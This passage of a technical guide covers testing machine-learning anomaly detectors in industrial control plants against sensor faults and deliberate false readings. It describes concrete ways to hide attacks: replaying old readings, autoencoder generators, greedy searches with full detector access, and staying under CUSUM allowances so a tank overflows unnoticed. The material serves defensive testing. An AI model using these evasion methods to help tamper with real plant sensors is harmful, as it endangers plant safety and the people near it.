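| TimeCompress (timing) | Half the window runs at ten times its true speed, then holds the last value if the data run out | Ten minutes of filling appear within one |
| StuckSensor (availability) | The sensor repeats one value for almost the whole window | A flat line |
| MissingData (availability) | All sensors repeat their last value for half the window | All 40 readings go flat together |

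The benchmark simulates "drift" as a constant offset, but a real gauge's readings often drift gradually over weeks. Plant tests should also include a slow ramp, because it lacks the sudden jump that a detector might flag.

The eight faults also leave out a constant delay, which a wrong clock produces. Suppose the clock in the tank's PLC is two minutes slow. A level measured at 12:02 is stamped 12:00, and preprocessing pairs it with the supply-main pressure that another PLC measured at 12:00. During steady filling, this shifts the level by only 20 millimetres. But whenever the pump starts, the tank appears to fill for two minutes before the pressure responds, and a detector may raise an alarm each time.

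When the network fails, a gateway may buffer 20 minutes of readings and send them all once the connection returns. If the historian timestamps them on arrival, 20 minutes of filling appears to take a few seconds. Testers can reproduce clock errors by shifting one PLC's readings by ten seconds, two minutes and ten minutes, and buffering errors by holding back a block of readings and releasing it at once. False alarms that cluster around pump starts suggest a clock problem.

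### How an old reading passes for a new one

Much control equipment also repeats the last value when data stop arriving. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, explain that a PLC works in cycles and uses whatever value is in its memory. If no new reading arrives, it reuses the old one, with no indication of how old it is.

The rest of the system may not detect stale data either. Many devices report a reading only when it has changed significantly, because the link cannot carry every value. A gap in reports can therefore mean either that the reading has not changed significantly or that the connection has failed. The receiving system should request an update when a timer runs out, but it often restarts the timer as soon as it sends the request, whether or not it receives a reply. Tests at Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere found several ways for stale data to persist indefinitely.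 In the most common one, a connection stayed open without carrying any data, and the system never reported the sensor as offline.

The harm depends on which reading freezes and when. Krotofil and colleagues simulated the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant with a varying feed, froze one sensor at a time at its highest or lowest value, and measured how long the process stayed within its safety limits. With the reactor temperature frozen at its highest value, the process stayed within them for 39 minutes. With the flow of one raw material frozen at its lowest, it did so for 22 hours, and only five runs ended in a shutdown. Freezing the reactor pressure at its lowest value led to a shutdown in about eight and a half hours, but freezing it at its highest value never did.

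The moment at which a reading freezes matters because the controller keeps correcting for as long as the frozen reading differs from the target. The controllers in this simulation also add up the error over time, so the correction grows. A reading that freezes on target causes little correction. When the simulated plant ran steadily and its readings stayed near their targets, the time until shutdown more than doubled for three of the sensors.

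Krotofil and colleagues studied an attacker who picks the worst moment to block a sensor. Accidental outages start at random times, but a plant with hundreds of sensors will eventually have an outage at a bad time. Tests that freeze a sensor's reading should therefore start the freeze at peaks and troughs as well as at random times. Soft sensors that send their estimates to a controller need the same tests, since a frozen input can hold the estimate above or below the target for hours.

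### Checking that flags and age limits work

OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging plant data, can send a quality code and timestamps with each value. The OPC Foundation's *7 Data Access specific usage of Services* leaves the receiving program to detect stale data from the timestamps. It explicitly rules out using the code Uncertain_LastUsableValue to flag stale data, even though the code looks like a warning about it.

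The receiving program can also set a maximum age for the value it requests. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read*, a server whose stored copy is too old should fetch a new value from the device. If it can't meet the limit, it returns a "best effort" value instead of rejecting the request. A request for data no more than five seconds old can therefore succeed and return an older value. The OPC Foundation's *5.11.2.2 Parameters* specifies that the server should attempt a new reading if the limit is zero and return a stored value if the limit is the highest possible. Some software applies the limit only if a programmer adds that feature. Tahvanainen (2018), in *maxage parameter*, a reply on the forum of the software supplier Prosys, explained that the company's server toolkit did not apply it automatically.

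Engineers therefore shouldn't rely on an age limit in a configuration file until someone has tested it. In the invented plant, the level rises by at most 10 millimetres a minute. If the engineers allow 50 of the 150 millimetres of safety margin for stale data, a level reading may be at most five minutes old. On a test rig, the tester stops the gauge's updates but leaves the connection open, then records the value, timestamp and quality code shown in SCADA, in the historian and at the model's input. At four minutes nothing should have happened, but by six the function should have received a warning and acted on it. The tester then repeats the trial with the cable unplugged and with the gateway restarting, because the software may handle each case differently.

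Preprocessing often removes the warning. If software fills a gap with the last value and passes on only numbers, the model gets no sign that anything is missing. A gateway can also stamp an old value with its own current time. Conversely, a strict age limit can flag a correct reading. If a gauge reports only changes and the tank level stays constant all night, the reading is still correct but its timestamp is old. A regular message confirming that the gauge is still connected avoids this, where the equipment supports one.

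None of these measures catches a gauge whose float has jammed, because the gauge reports the wrong level but still sends its messages on time and with good quality codes.

### A frozen level while the tank fills

A gauge does the most harm when it jams at a reading just below 2.20 metres, because the PLC then never stops the pump and the 40 minutes allowed for the alarm begin.

The plant has no recording of an overflow, but the tester can use a recording of an ordinary fill, in which the water rises from 1.60 to 2.20 metres in an hour. The tester freezes the level reading at 1.80 metres and leaves the other 39 readings unchanged. In the altered recording, the tank keeps filling for 40 minutes while the level reading stays constant.

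| Minutes after the freeze | True level | Reading | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 m | 1.80 m | 0 |
| 1 | 1.81 m | 1.80 m | 0.05 |
| 15 | 1.95 m | 1.80 m | 0.75 |
| 40 | 2.20 m | 1.80 m | 2.0 |

Suppose the detector examines 60 seconds of readings at a time. The true level rises by only 0.05 standard deviations in that time, so a flat line looks almost the same as a rising one. Even if the network predicted the rise exactly, the frozen gauge would add at most 0.05² / 40, or about 0.00006, to the score, which is too little for any usable threshold to detect. A detector that examined 40 minutes at once could capture the full error of two standard deviations, but averaging the squared error over 40 sensors would still reduce its contribution to 0.1.

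This detector would probably fail. Two possible remedies are to score each sensor separately over a longer period and to use a volume check that needs no machine learning. In 15 minutes the pump adds 7.5 cubic metres, which should raise the level in a 50-square-metre tank by 150 millimetres. If the reading hasn't moved, the alarm can sound with 25 minutes to spare.

There was ample data for such a check at Buncefield. *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (Process Engineering, 2006) reports that petrol kept arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour while the gauge reading stayed flat. By 5.20am, when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had gone in with no change on the gauge. The gauging system had a function that could raise an alarm if a tank's actual movement differed from the one the operator had entered. According to the JRC, it appears that nobody had set it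 up correctly for that tank. A test should therefore cover the check as installed on each tank, with its real settings.

The clean run uses the same hour without the freeze, and neither the detector nor the volume check should raise an alarm. A night with the pump off should also raise no alarm, since the level should be flat then. Finally, the tester repeats the freeze at 2.19 metres in the process simulator, where the pump actually keeps running.

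### The degradation ratio

For models that output numbers, SensorFault-Bench expresses the comparison with the clean run as a ratio. Its four datasets cover air quality in Beijing (12 input channels), a turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm (65), an electricity transformer (7) and road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area (862). Every model receives 96 hours of hourly readings. For the Beijing and turbine data, it predicts a single quantity over the next six hours, fine-particle pollution for Beijing and power for the turbine. For the transformer and traffic data, it predicts every channel over the next 96 hours.

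Windmann and colleagues drew 10,000 test windows from each dataset and ran each model on them, first clean and then with each of the eight faults. They chose a new random severity for every window and fault, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. For every fault except MissingData, a higher severity also means more affected sensors, up to half of them. The *degradation ratio* for a fault is

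$$D = \frac{\text{mean squared error with the fault}}{\text{mean squared error on clean data}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the fault did no harm on average, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the squared error. A model's headline score is the highest of its eight ratios.

The simplest forecaster for the wind turbine predicts that power will stay at its last reading. Its error on clean data is 0.389, with each channel scaled to a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Of the faults, noise raises the error most, to 0.514, so the ratio of worst-fault error to clean error is 0.514 / 0.389 = 1.32.

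The rise can be worked out by hand. Noise in the last power reading passes straight into the forecast. At severity *s* it adds *s*² to the squared error, but only when power is among the noisy channels, which happens in about *s*/2 of the windows. Averaging over all severities gives

$$\int_0^1 s^2 \cdot \frac{s}{2}\, ds = \frac{1}{8} = 0.125$$

and 0.389 + 0.125 = 0.514. If the strongest noise were half as large, the rise would be only 0.031 and the ratio 1.08. A ratio therefore means little without the severity scale behind it.

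A very small clean error can also inflate the ratio. When the task was to predict only the transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead, the naive forecaster's ratio was about 7.5 because its clean error was 0.021. Its error under noise was 0.160, which is lower than many of the benchmark's clean errors. Testers should report both errors with the ratio.

### The best clean model is not always the best faulty one

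The model with the lowest error on clean data can perform worse than others when sensors fail. The table compares several of the benchmark's models, each under its own worst fault.

| Data | Model | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, a convolutional network | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.18 |
| Wind turbine | GRU, a recurrent network | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 |
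| Wind turbine | Chronos-2, a foundation model | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.16 |
| Traffic | PatchTST, a transformer | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 |
| Traffic | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| Traffic | Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91 |
| Traffic | Previous day repeated | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 |

On the turbine, ModernTCN is slightly better than GRU with clean data and clearly worse under faults. On traffic, PatchTST has the lowest clean error by a wide margin but does worse than ModernTCN under faults. Repeating the previous day has a lower ratio than either, but only because its forecasts are already poor with clean data.

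Windmann and colleagues retrained the models twice with different random seeds, and the same models performed best on each measure. But the reversals depend on how severe the faults are. When the researchers made mild faults more common, ModernTCN matched GRU on the turbine, and PatchTST again performed best on traffic. A plant with mostly small faults might therefore do better with the model that has the lowest error on clean data, so the fault severities used in a test should come from the plant's own records where possible.

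Two versions of the same design can also have very different ratios. On the Beijing data, PatchTST had a ratio of 1.38 in one training run and 3.46 in another, although the clean errors were almost identical. In the second run, a runner-up with only 0.7% higher clean validation error had a ratio of 1.33. Passing a fault test is therefore weak evidence about the next version of a model. When several candidates are nearly tied on clean data, the fault test is a good way to choose between them.

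Chronos-2 was trained on other data and forecast these four datasets without further training. This approach is attractive for a plant with few records, but the results were poor. On the Beijing data Chronos-2 was about as accurate as repeating the last value, and on the turbine data it was less accurate than that. On the transformer and traffic data it had the highest ratio of all the models, and a stuck sensor was the worst fault on both. Windmann and colleagues suggest that the model has to infer from context whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a steady process, but they did not test this. Chronos-2 is the only foundation model in the benchmark, so the result may not hold for others.

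### Why no hardening method won everywhere

Windmann and colleagues also tried seven ways to make models more robust. The table gives the average change in the worst-fault ratio for five of them. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: train on small input errors chosen to do the most harm | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
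| Randomised training: train on random input errors | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation: train on simulated sensor faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble: combine several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| RevIN: rescale each window by its own average and spread | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

The most damaging faults on the Beijing and turbine datasets were mostly value faults, especially noise, and the two methods that train on altered numbers helped most there. On the traffic dataset, the most damaging faults were frozen and missing data, and those two methods did not help against them.

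Which type of fault is worst seems to depend largely on what the model has to predict. When the researchers kept the transformer's inputs the same but had the models predict only the oil temperature 96 hours ahead, the worst fault changed from an availability fault to a value fault for all seven models. Soft sensors also estimate a single quantity, so value faults may be a good first test for them.

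Fault augmentation appears to help on all four datasets, but on Beijing and the turbine the effect changed sign between training runs. On traffic, the average gain in the main run came largely from PatchTST, while two of the other four models got worse. RevIN lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data, which an engineer who looked only at clean error would have counted as an improvement, but it raised the ratio on all four datasets. A stuck or offset sensor changes the average and spread that RevIN uses for scaling, which may distort the whole window.

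A low ratio supports a claim of robustness only against these eight faults at these severities. Windmann and colleagues state that the scores can't certify safety or set operating limits, and that a plant must still check its model against the plant's own recorded faults. The benchmark does not estimate how often faults occur, and the same severity may not be equally serious for different kinds of sensor. It also leaves out closed-loop effects and models that receive an explicit marker for missing data. In the main results, no model's worst fault was a timing fault, but those results use hourly data. A detector that compares readings second by second could be far more sensitive to a wrong clock.

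### Choosing simultaneous faults

SensorFault-Bench injects one type of fault at a time, though real faults often occur together. Even 40 sensors form 780 pairs, so testers have to choose a few to test.

The best faults to test together are those that share a cause. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. In a plant, the shared cause may be a faulty power supply, cable, PLC or clock, or a faulty reference that a technician used to calibrate several gauges. Testers can list these causes from wiring diagrams and maintenance schedules alone.

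In the invented plant, a broken network connection to the tank's PLC would freeze all nine of the tank's readings in SCADA. If the connection broke while the pump was off, the nine readings would agree with one another, and the volume check would calculate no inflow. When the pump next started, only the supply-main pressure would show that it had. The PLC would still have the true level and should stop the pump in time, but until the connection returned, neither the operators nor the detector could tell if it failed to.

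Other pairs of faults are worth testing because one fault disables the protection against the other. For example, the volume check catches a stuck level gauge only if the inlet flow meter works, so the tester should freeze the gauge while the meter falsely reads zero.

Faults that occur in sequence can matter as much as simultaneous ones. In the simulated chemical plant, Krotofil and colleagues first froze a flow reading at the separator, which made the liquid level there swing widely. They then froze the level reading at its lowest point, and the plant shut down after 3.4 hours. When they froze only the level reading during steady running, the plant took 12 hours to shut down. Testers can look for similar pairs by running each fault alone in the simulator and noting which other readings swing. They can then repeat the fault and freeze one of those readings at its peak or trough.

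## Testing with deliberately manipulated sensor data

Testers can copy accidental sensor faults from a plant's records. An attacker, however, chooses the false readings, and would pick the ones that do the most damage without setting off the detector. Testers have to find those readings, usually with a search program. If the search misses them, the test overstates how well the detector works.

### Why random faults are a poor substitute

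Suppose an attacker wants to make it look as if no water is flowing into the invented plant's tank, and four of the tank's readings must agree with one another to within a tenth of a standard deviation. A fault simulator might draw each error at random from between minus two and plus two standard deviations. Any one reading would then be close enough about 5% of the time, and all four about once in 160,000 tries. The match would also have to last the 80 minutes the tank takes to overflow, but a random match would last only a second.

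Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, point out that fault-detection research has concentrated on errors with a known structure, such as a constant bias. An attacker can send any sequence of values, so a detector designed for errors with a particular statistical pattern may miss many attacks.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) shows how easily a detector can get a perfect score. On a room-sized water-treatment test bed, a controller starts an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. The researchers tested one detector that judged each moment separately and another that added up errors over time. Both caught a false high pH signal that kept the pump running. When the pump ignored "off" commands but reported that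 it was off, only the second detector raised an alarm. It also caught several random attacks, and would have scored a "100% detection rate" on them, but only because random attacks are easy to detect.

### Replaying old readings

Replay is the simplest attack to test because it needs no knowledge of the detector and no computation. Erba and colleagues replayed readings from the same hour on an earlier day because many processes follow a daily rhythm. They made sure the replayed period contained no attack.

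Later tests of reconstruction-based detectors have followed the design of these experiments. The table gives the detector's recall after three kinds of concealment. Lower recall means a more successful attack.

| Data and recall before concealment | Sensors changed | Replay | Learned generator | Search with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, 0.60 | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
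| BATADAL | 4 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL | One PLC's sensors | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, 0.68 | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| WADI | 30 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| WADI | 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Full replay conceals an attack because the detector receives readings that are actually normal. Replaying only some of the sensors can make the attack easier to detect, because the old readings contradict the live ones. With 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors replayed, the detector caught far more of the attack than it did with no concealment.

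In Erba and colleagues' own results, replay sometimes works when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, although they conclude that it fails. On WADI, replaying 70 of the 82 sensors lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying four lowered it to 0.44. On BATADAL, replaying the sensors of one PLC lowered it to 0.36, almost as far as the two more sophisticated attacks did. The choice of sensors probably explains much of this. Except in the one-PLC tests, the researchers replayed the sensors that had been most useful to the search attack, which may not be the best ones to replay. Test plans should therefore also include replay for attackers who control only some of the sensors.

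A replay test can be too easy for the detector if the reading jumps when the replay begins. If the live level is 2.15 metres and the recorded level is 1.90, the reading drops by 250 millimetres in a second. A patient attacker would wait until the two matched, so the tester should too. The test can also be too easy if the replay omits a reading it was meant to include. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, noticed that one of BATADAL's concealed attacks replayed a tank's level but not its valve status, although the organisers had reported replaying both. The paper's detectors found the concealed attacks through related readings that had not been replayed.

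### Training a generator on normal readings

An attacker who can't replay every sensor needs false readings that fit the live ones. Erba and colleagues produced them without any access to the detector, using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The attacker trains it only on recorded normal readings. After disturbing the process, the attacker passes the abnormal readings through the autoencoder, which makes them closer to the normal readings it learned, and sends the output to SCADA.

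The method works because the attacker's network and the detector have both learned how the same plant behaves. The software corrects some of the output, for example by rounding a pump status of 0.8 to 1.

The attack takes little computing time. On a laptop, training took 36 seconds for BATADAL and about eight minutes for WADI, and generating each set of false readings then took 2 to 5 milliseconds. Trained on only 5% of BATADAL's year of normal data, the generator still reduced recall to 0.22, compared with 0.14 when trained on all of it.

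The attack also transferred to detectors with other designs. Erba and colleagues built two more for BATADAL, one with a recurrent network and one with a convolutional network. When the attacker controlled all 43 sensors, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 on the recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the convolutional one. With four sensors, it fell only to 0.38 and 0.50, respectively. Changing the type of network is therefore a weak defence. But all three detectors were trained on the same data and checked for the same kind of error, so the result does not show that the generator would fool a different kind of check, such as one based on the volume of water in the tank.

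### Searching with full access to the detector

An attacker with a copy of the detector can try out false readings before sending them. If *x* is the true set of *n* readings, *δ* the changes and *x̂* the detector's reproduction of the changed readings, Erba and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat{x}_i-(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)^2$$

The attacker may change only the permitted sensors, must finish before the next reading is due, and succeeds once the error falls below the alarm threshold.

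The search changes one sensor at a time. It finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that reduces the total error most. It then repeats this for whichever reading now has the largest error. The search stops when the detector no longer flags the readings, when too many attempts in a row bring no improvement, or when it reaches a limit on total attempts. For WADI, the limits were 40 attempts in a row without improvement and 300 attempts in total.

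Manipulating four of WADI's 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12, which is the work's best-known result. Manipulating only two reduced it to 0.25. These attackers knew everything about the detector and could manipulate the most useful sensors, but the attacker limited to one PLC did equally well.

A detector with a recall of 0.12 can still raise the alarm in time. Over an 80-minute overflow, it would flag almost ten minutes of readings. If some of those readings come early enough, the hypothetical plant's detector could still meet its 40-minute limit. Testers should therefore record the time of the first alarm in each concealed attack as well as the recall.

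In a live attack, the search must also finish before the next sensor reading is due. On WADI it took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so with readings every second, some results probably came too late. In the live trial on WADI, readings came only every ten seconds, which gave the search more time. A test meant to represent a live attack should count a late result as a failure.

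### When hiding the attack undoes the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai concluded nearly the opposite, that an attacker can evade their detector only by giving up the physical damage. They took 18 sensor-falsification attacks from the SWaT recordings and searched for versions that their detector would not flag. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

In one of these attacks, a false high level reading makes the PLC let a tank run empty. When the detector watched only that level sensor, the search found false readings that stayed high and raised no alarm. When the researchers added a second reading to the model, the search still found values that the detector accepted, but they were so close to the true ones that the tank would no longer have run empty. The other attacks were at least as hard to hide. When the researchers limited each change to 0.05,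 the search failed every time.

| | Erba and colleagues | Kravchik and Shabtai |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the false readings | The detector and SCADA | The controller and the detector |
| What causes the damage | A separate manipulation of the process | The false readings themselves |
| What raises an alarm | The average squared error over all sensors | The largest error on any one sensor |
| Where they tested | Two datasets and a live test bed | Recorded SWaT data |

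The first two rows explain much of the disagreement. Erba and colleagues' attacker can send the detector any harmless-looking values because the damage is already happening elsewhere, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker has to mislead the controller and avoid triggering the detector with the same false level. The alarm rule also matters, since an average over 82 sensors can hide an error that stands out on a single sensor.

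Kravchik and Shabtai consider their own attacker more realistic, but that depends on where the attacker gets in. Someone who tampers with a gauge is in the position they describe, but someone who takes over a PLC can disturb the process and send SCADA readings that don't match it. Since attackers have been probing PLCs, a plant should test against both kinds of attacker.

The search is another reason for caution because, as published, it reduces the detector's error and keeps readings within valid limits but does not reward damage. It can therefore drift back towards harmless readings even if there are harmful ones that the detector would accept. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that other attacks might succeed and that they couldn't check any physical effect on a real plant.

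Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, made the false reading itself the target. They used the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, where false readings also reach the controllers. For each of five safety-critical sensors, a model predicts the reading from other sensors and from control signals. The attacker tries to push one critical reading as far as possible from its true value, on three conditions:

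- every detector's residual stays within its threshold;
- no more than a set number of sensors change;
- where the plant limits the change on a single sensor, the attack respects that limit.

For linear models, standard optimisation software can solve this directly. For neural networks, the method replaced each network with a linear approximation, took a small step, and checked the result against the real network. If the real network would have raised an alarm, the method halved the step and tried again.

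The hidden attacks were still highly effective, most of all on the level in the stripper, one of the plant's vessels, and least on the reactor temperature. The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than the linear models but were often much easier to mislead. A search that accounts for damage can therefore find hidden attacks even when the controller receives the false readings. The plant and detectors differ from Kravchik and Shabtai's, so this does not refute their result on SWaT, but their search was too weak to be conclusive.

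### Measuring the harm that stays hidden

An attacker who knows the detector can always stay just below its threshold. Recall is then zero for every detector, so it cannot be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how much harm the attacker can do without triggering an alarm, and weigh it against the detector's false alarm rate.

The poster *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* plots the largest hidden deviation, in metres, against the expected time between false alarms, in minutes. To get one point, a tester chooses a threshold, runs the detector on normal data and calculates the average time between false alarms. The tester then runs the strongest attack that stays below the threshold and records the deviation it achieves. Repeating this with other thresholds gives a curve for each detector, and the detector with the lower curve is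 better.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) explains that a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets a hidden attacker do more harm. Engineers can use the curve to make this trade-off explicit. At the invented plant, which allows one false alarm a week, they would read off the hidden deviation at that rate and compare it with the 400 millimetres between the normal stop level and the latest safe alarm.

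Urbina and colleagues tested detectors of manipulated sensor data on a test bed, on data from a working system with more than 100 PLCs, and in simulations. At the same rate of false alarms, detectors that added up errors over time limited the harm better than those that judged each moment separately, although most earlier research had used the second kind. Models that included relationships between sensors also did better. The amount of harm depended partly on the control program, so a detector's results may not hold after engineers retune the controller.

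In a noisy process, the largest possible deviation may be so unlikely that it is a poor measure of an attack's impact. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) instead proposes using the probability that a critical quantity leaves its safe range. For the example tank, this would be the chance that the water passes 2.60 metres before an alarm.

### A worked limit for a cumulative-sum detector

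The harm that can stay hidden from a *cumulative-sum detector* (CUSUM) is simple enough to calculate by hand. The detector keeps a running total *S*. After each reading it adds the size of the residual *r*, subtracts an allowance *b*, and sets the total to zero if the result is negative:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b)$$

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance keeps small everyday errors from adding up.

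Starting from zero, the total after *N* readings is at least the sum of all the residuals minus *N* × *b*. If no alarm has sounded, it is also no more than *h*. Therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}|r_k| \le N b + h$$

Suppose the detector predicts each level by taking the last reported level and adding the expected rise. Suppose also that there is no noise. If the attacker adds a false step, it appears in only one residual, because the next prediction starts from the false value. The residuals then add up to the whole false change, as long as every step goes the same way. With *b* = 0.5 millimetres, *h* = 10 millimetres and 600 one-second readings, the largest hidden change is

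$$600 \times 0.5 + 10 = 310 \text{ millimetres}$$

An attacker can reach this limit with a first step of 10.5 millimetres and steps of 0.5 millimetres after that. A detector that keeps no running total and flags only single residuals above 2 millimetres would allow 600 × 2 = 1,200 millimetres in the same ten minutes.

Even the cumulative-sum detector can miss an attack on the invented tank. If an attacker holds the gauge's signal at 2.19 metres, the PLC never stops the pump. The water rises by 10 millimetres a minute, or about 0.17 millimetres a second. Each residual is smaller than the allowance, so the detector's total stays at zero while the tank overflows.

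A smaller allowance would help, but noise limits how small it can be. Murguia and Ruths, who work with squared residuals, show that if the allowance is too low, the total grows in normal operation until it causes a false alarm, however high the limit. If a gauge has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ, two successive readings differ by about 1.13σ on average. An allowance of 0.5 millimetres therefore works only if σ is below 0.44 millimetres. If σ were 5 millimetres, the allowance would have to be at least 5.6 millimetres, and an attacker could then hide a change greater than the tank's three-metre depth in ten minutes.

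Comparing one-minute averages works much better because averaging 60 readings reduces the noise by a factor of almost eight and gives the attacker one allowance a minute instead of 60.

| What the detector compares | Allowance *b* | Limit *h* | Largest hidden change in 40 minutes | Noise must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second readings | 0.5 mm | 10 mm | 1,210 mm | 0.44 mm |
| One-second readings | 0.15 mm | 10 mm | 370 mm | 0.13 mm |
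| One-minute averages | 2 mm | 10 mm | 90 mm | 14 mm |

The last column shows only when the total stops drifting upwards, so the engineers would still have to run the detector on many weeks of normal readings to find a limit that gives no more than one false alarm a week.

The 310-millimetre figure also depends on how the detector predicts the level. If it used water flows alone, a false change in the reported level would appear in every later residual, and the largest hidden error at any moment would be *b* + *h*, or 10.5 millimetres. But small flow-meter errors would build up over days, so a practical detector has to correct its estimate from the reported level now and then. Each correction gives an attacker a chance to move the estimate. If the attacker can also falsify the flow readings, neither limit holds.

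### Hiding among the usual false alarms

The calculation assumes an attacker who sets off no alarms. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, call this a *zero-alarm attack* and note that operators might find the silence suspicious. The silence is more suspicious when false alarms are normally frequent. Twelve hours without an alarm is ordinary if false alarms come once a week, but has a probability of only about six in a million if they arrive at random about once an hour.

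Hashemi and colleagues define a *hidden attack* as one that sets off alarms at exactly the usual rate. It is more dangerous than an attack that avoids alarms, because once a reading is going to cause an alarm anyway, the detector doesn't limit how false it can be. Testers therefore can't calculate the maximum harm from the detector alone, since the outcome depends on what operators do when an alarm sounds.

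In the invented plant, an attack that causes one alarm in a week looks like normal operation. Operators have a good chance of discovering it if they check the second level instrument after every alarm. If they usually clear the alarm and carry on, the tank overflows even though the detector raised an alarm. A test of hidden attacks should therefore include the alarm procedure, with operators who have not been told which alarms are real.

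Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and can read and change every sensor. They compare this assumption to designing a building for a 1,000-year earthquake. If the plant can tolerate the damage from this attacker, it can tolerate the damage from weaker ones. If it can't, a realistic attacker might still fail, so the tester should repeat the test with the access limits in the plant's attacker model.

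### Adaptive attacks

A defence often stops the attack that prompted it. Testers design an *adaptive attack* to get past a specific defence, so they have to design another whenever the defence changes.

Suppose the invented plant adds the volume check, so that falsifying the level alone causes an alarm within 15 minutes. An attacker who controls the tank's PLC can also set the inlet flow reading to zero, and a flat level then passes the check. If the engineers add the supply-main pressure to the check, this attacker can no longer make all the readings agree, because another PLC handles that pressure. The test should continue until the attacker has used all the access that the attacker model allows.

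Ghafouri and colleagues used this cycle to set thresholds. Their program finds the worst hidden attack, lowers the threshold on the sensor where it does the most harm, and raises the threshold where attacks do the least, so that total false alarms hardly change. It then computes a new attack against the new thresholds and repeats. This significantly reduced the harm from hidden attacks without adding false alarms. They tried it only on the linear models. Their target of one false alarm an hour would also be far too frequent for most control rooms.

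Randomised defences need particular care in testing. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* proposes changing the detector's threshold at random from one period to the next. An attack designed for the average threshold would often fail, but an adaptive attacker could stay below the lowest threshold and accept a smaller effect. Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to the detector's input made evasion harder, because the noise during the attack differed from the noise during the attacker's search for false readings that would evade detection. A stronger test would search for false readings that work on average over many random draws.

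An attack can be far more effective when the attacker knows more about the detector. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of neural-network detector on a liquid-mixing rig with a Siemens controller, using an attacker that learns by trial and error. Recall fell by 17% to 28% when the attacker did not know the detector, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. Reporting only the first range would make the same detectors look much better.

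### How a weak attack produces a false pass

High recall under attack can mean that the detector is good or that the attack is weak. On BATADAL, replaying 25 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94, so testing with replay alone would have been misleading. With the same number of sensors, the generator reduced recall to 0.37 and the search reduced it to 0.16.

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) report 95% accuracy for a model trained on manipulated samples. They used a method from image recognition to create 112,480 altered samples from SWaT's attack recording and added these to the normal data. They then trained three types of classifier on the mixture and tested them on the original attack recording.

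The altered samples came from the same recording that supplied the test, so the classifiers had been trained on close variants of the attacks in the test. The final test contained only the original attacks and none designed to fool the retrained classifiers. Because 396,019 of the recording's 449,919 rows are normal, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate, and one with 95% accuracy could still miss about 40% of the attack rows. Mustafa and colleagues' figure may show that the altered samples help a classifier recognise known attacks, but it is not evidence that the classifier resists an attacker who adapts.

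Testers can expose a weak attack by checking whether an attacker with more access ever does worse. This should never happen, because the attacker could leave the extra sensors alone. Erba and colleagues' results fail this check in places. On WADI, the generator reduced recall to 0.27 with four sensors but only to 0.31 with all 82. On BATADAL, the search with full access reduced recall to 0.14 with all the sensors, although the same attacker could have used plain replay, which reduced it to zero. These figures therefore show what particular methods achieved, and recall in the true worst case is lower. For each level of access, testers should report the best result from any method that an attacker with that access could use.

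Testers should also run the attack program against a detector they know to be weak. If it fails there, it probably has a bug. Kravchik and Shabtai's search passed this check by succeeding against the one-sensor model, which showed that it could find hidden attacks. Testers can also remove all limits on the attacker. If the program can change every sensor by any amount and the detector still catches the attack, the program is faulty, because a full replay would have worked.

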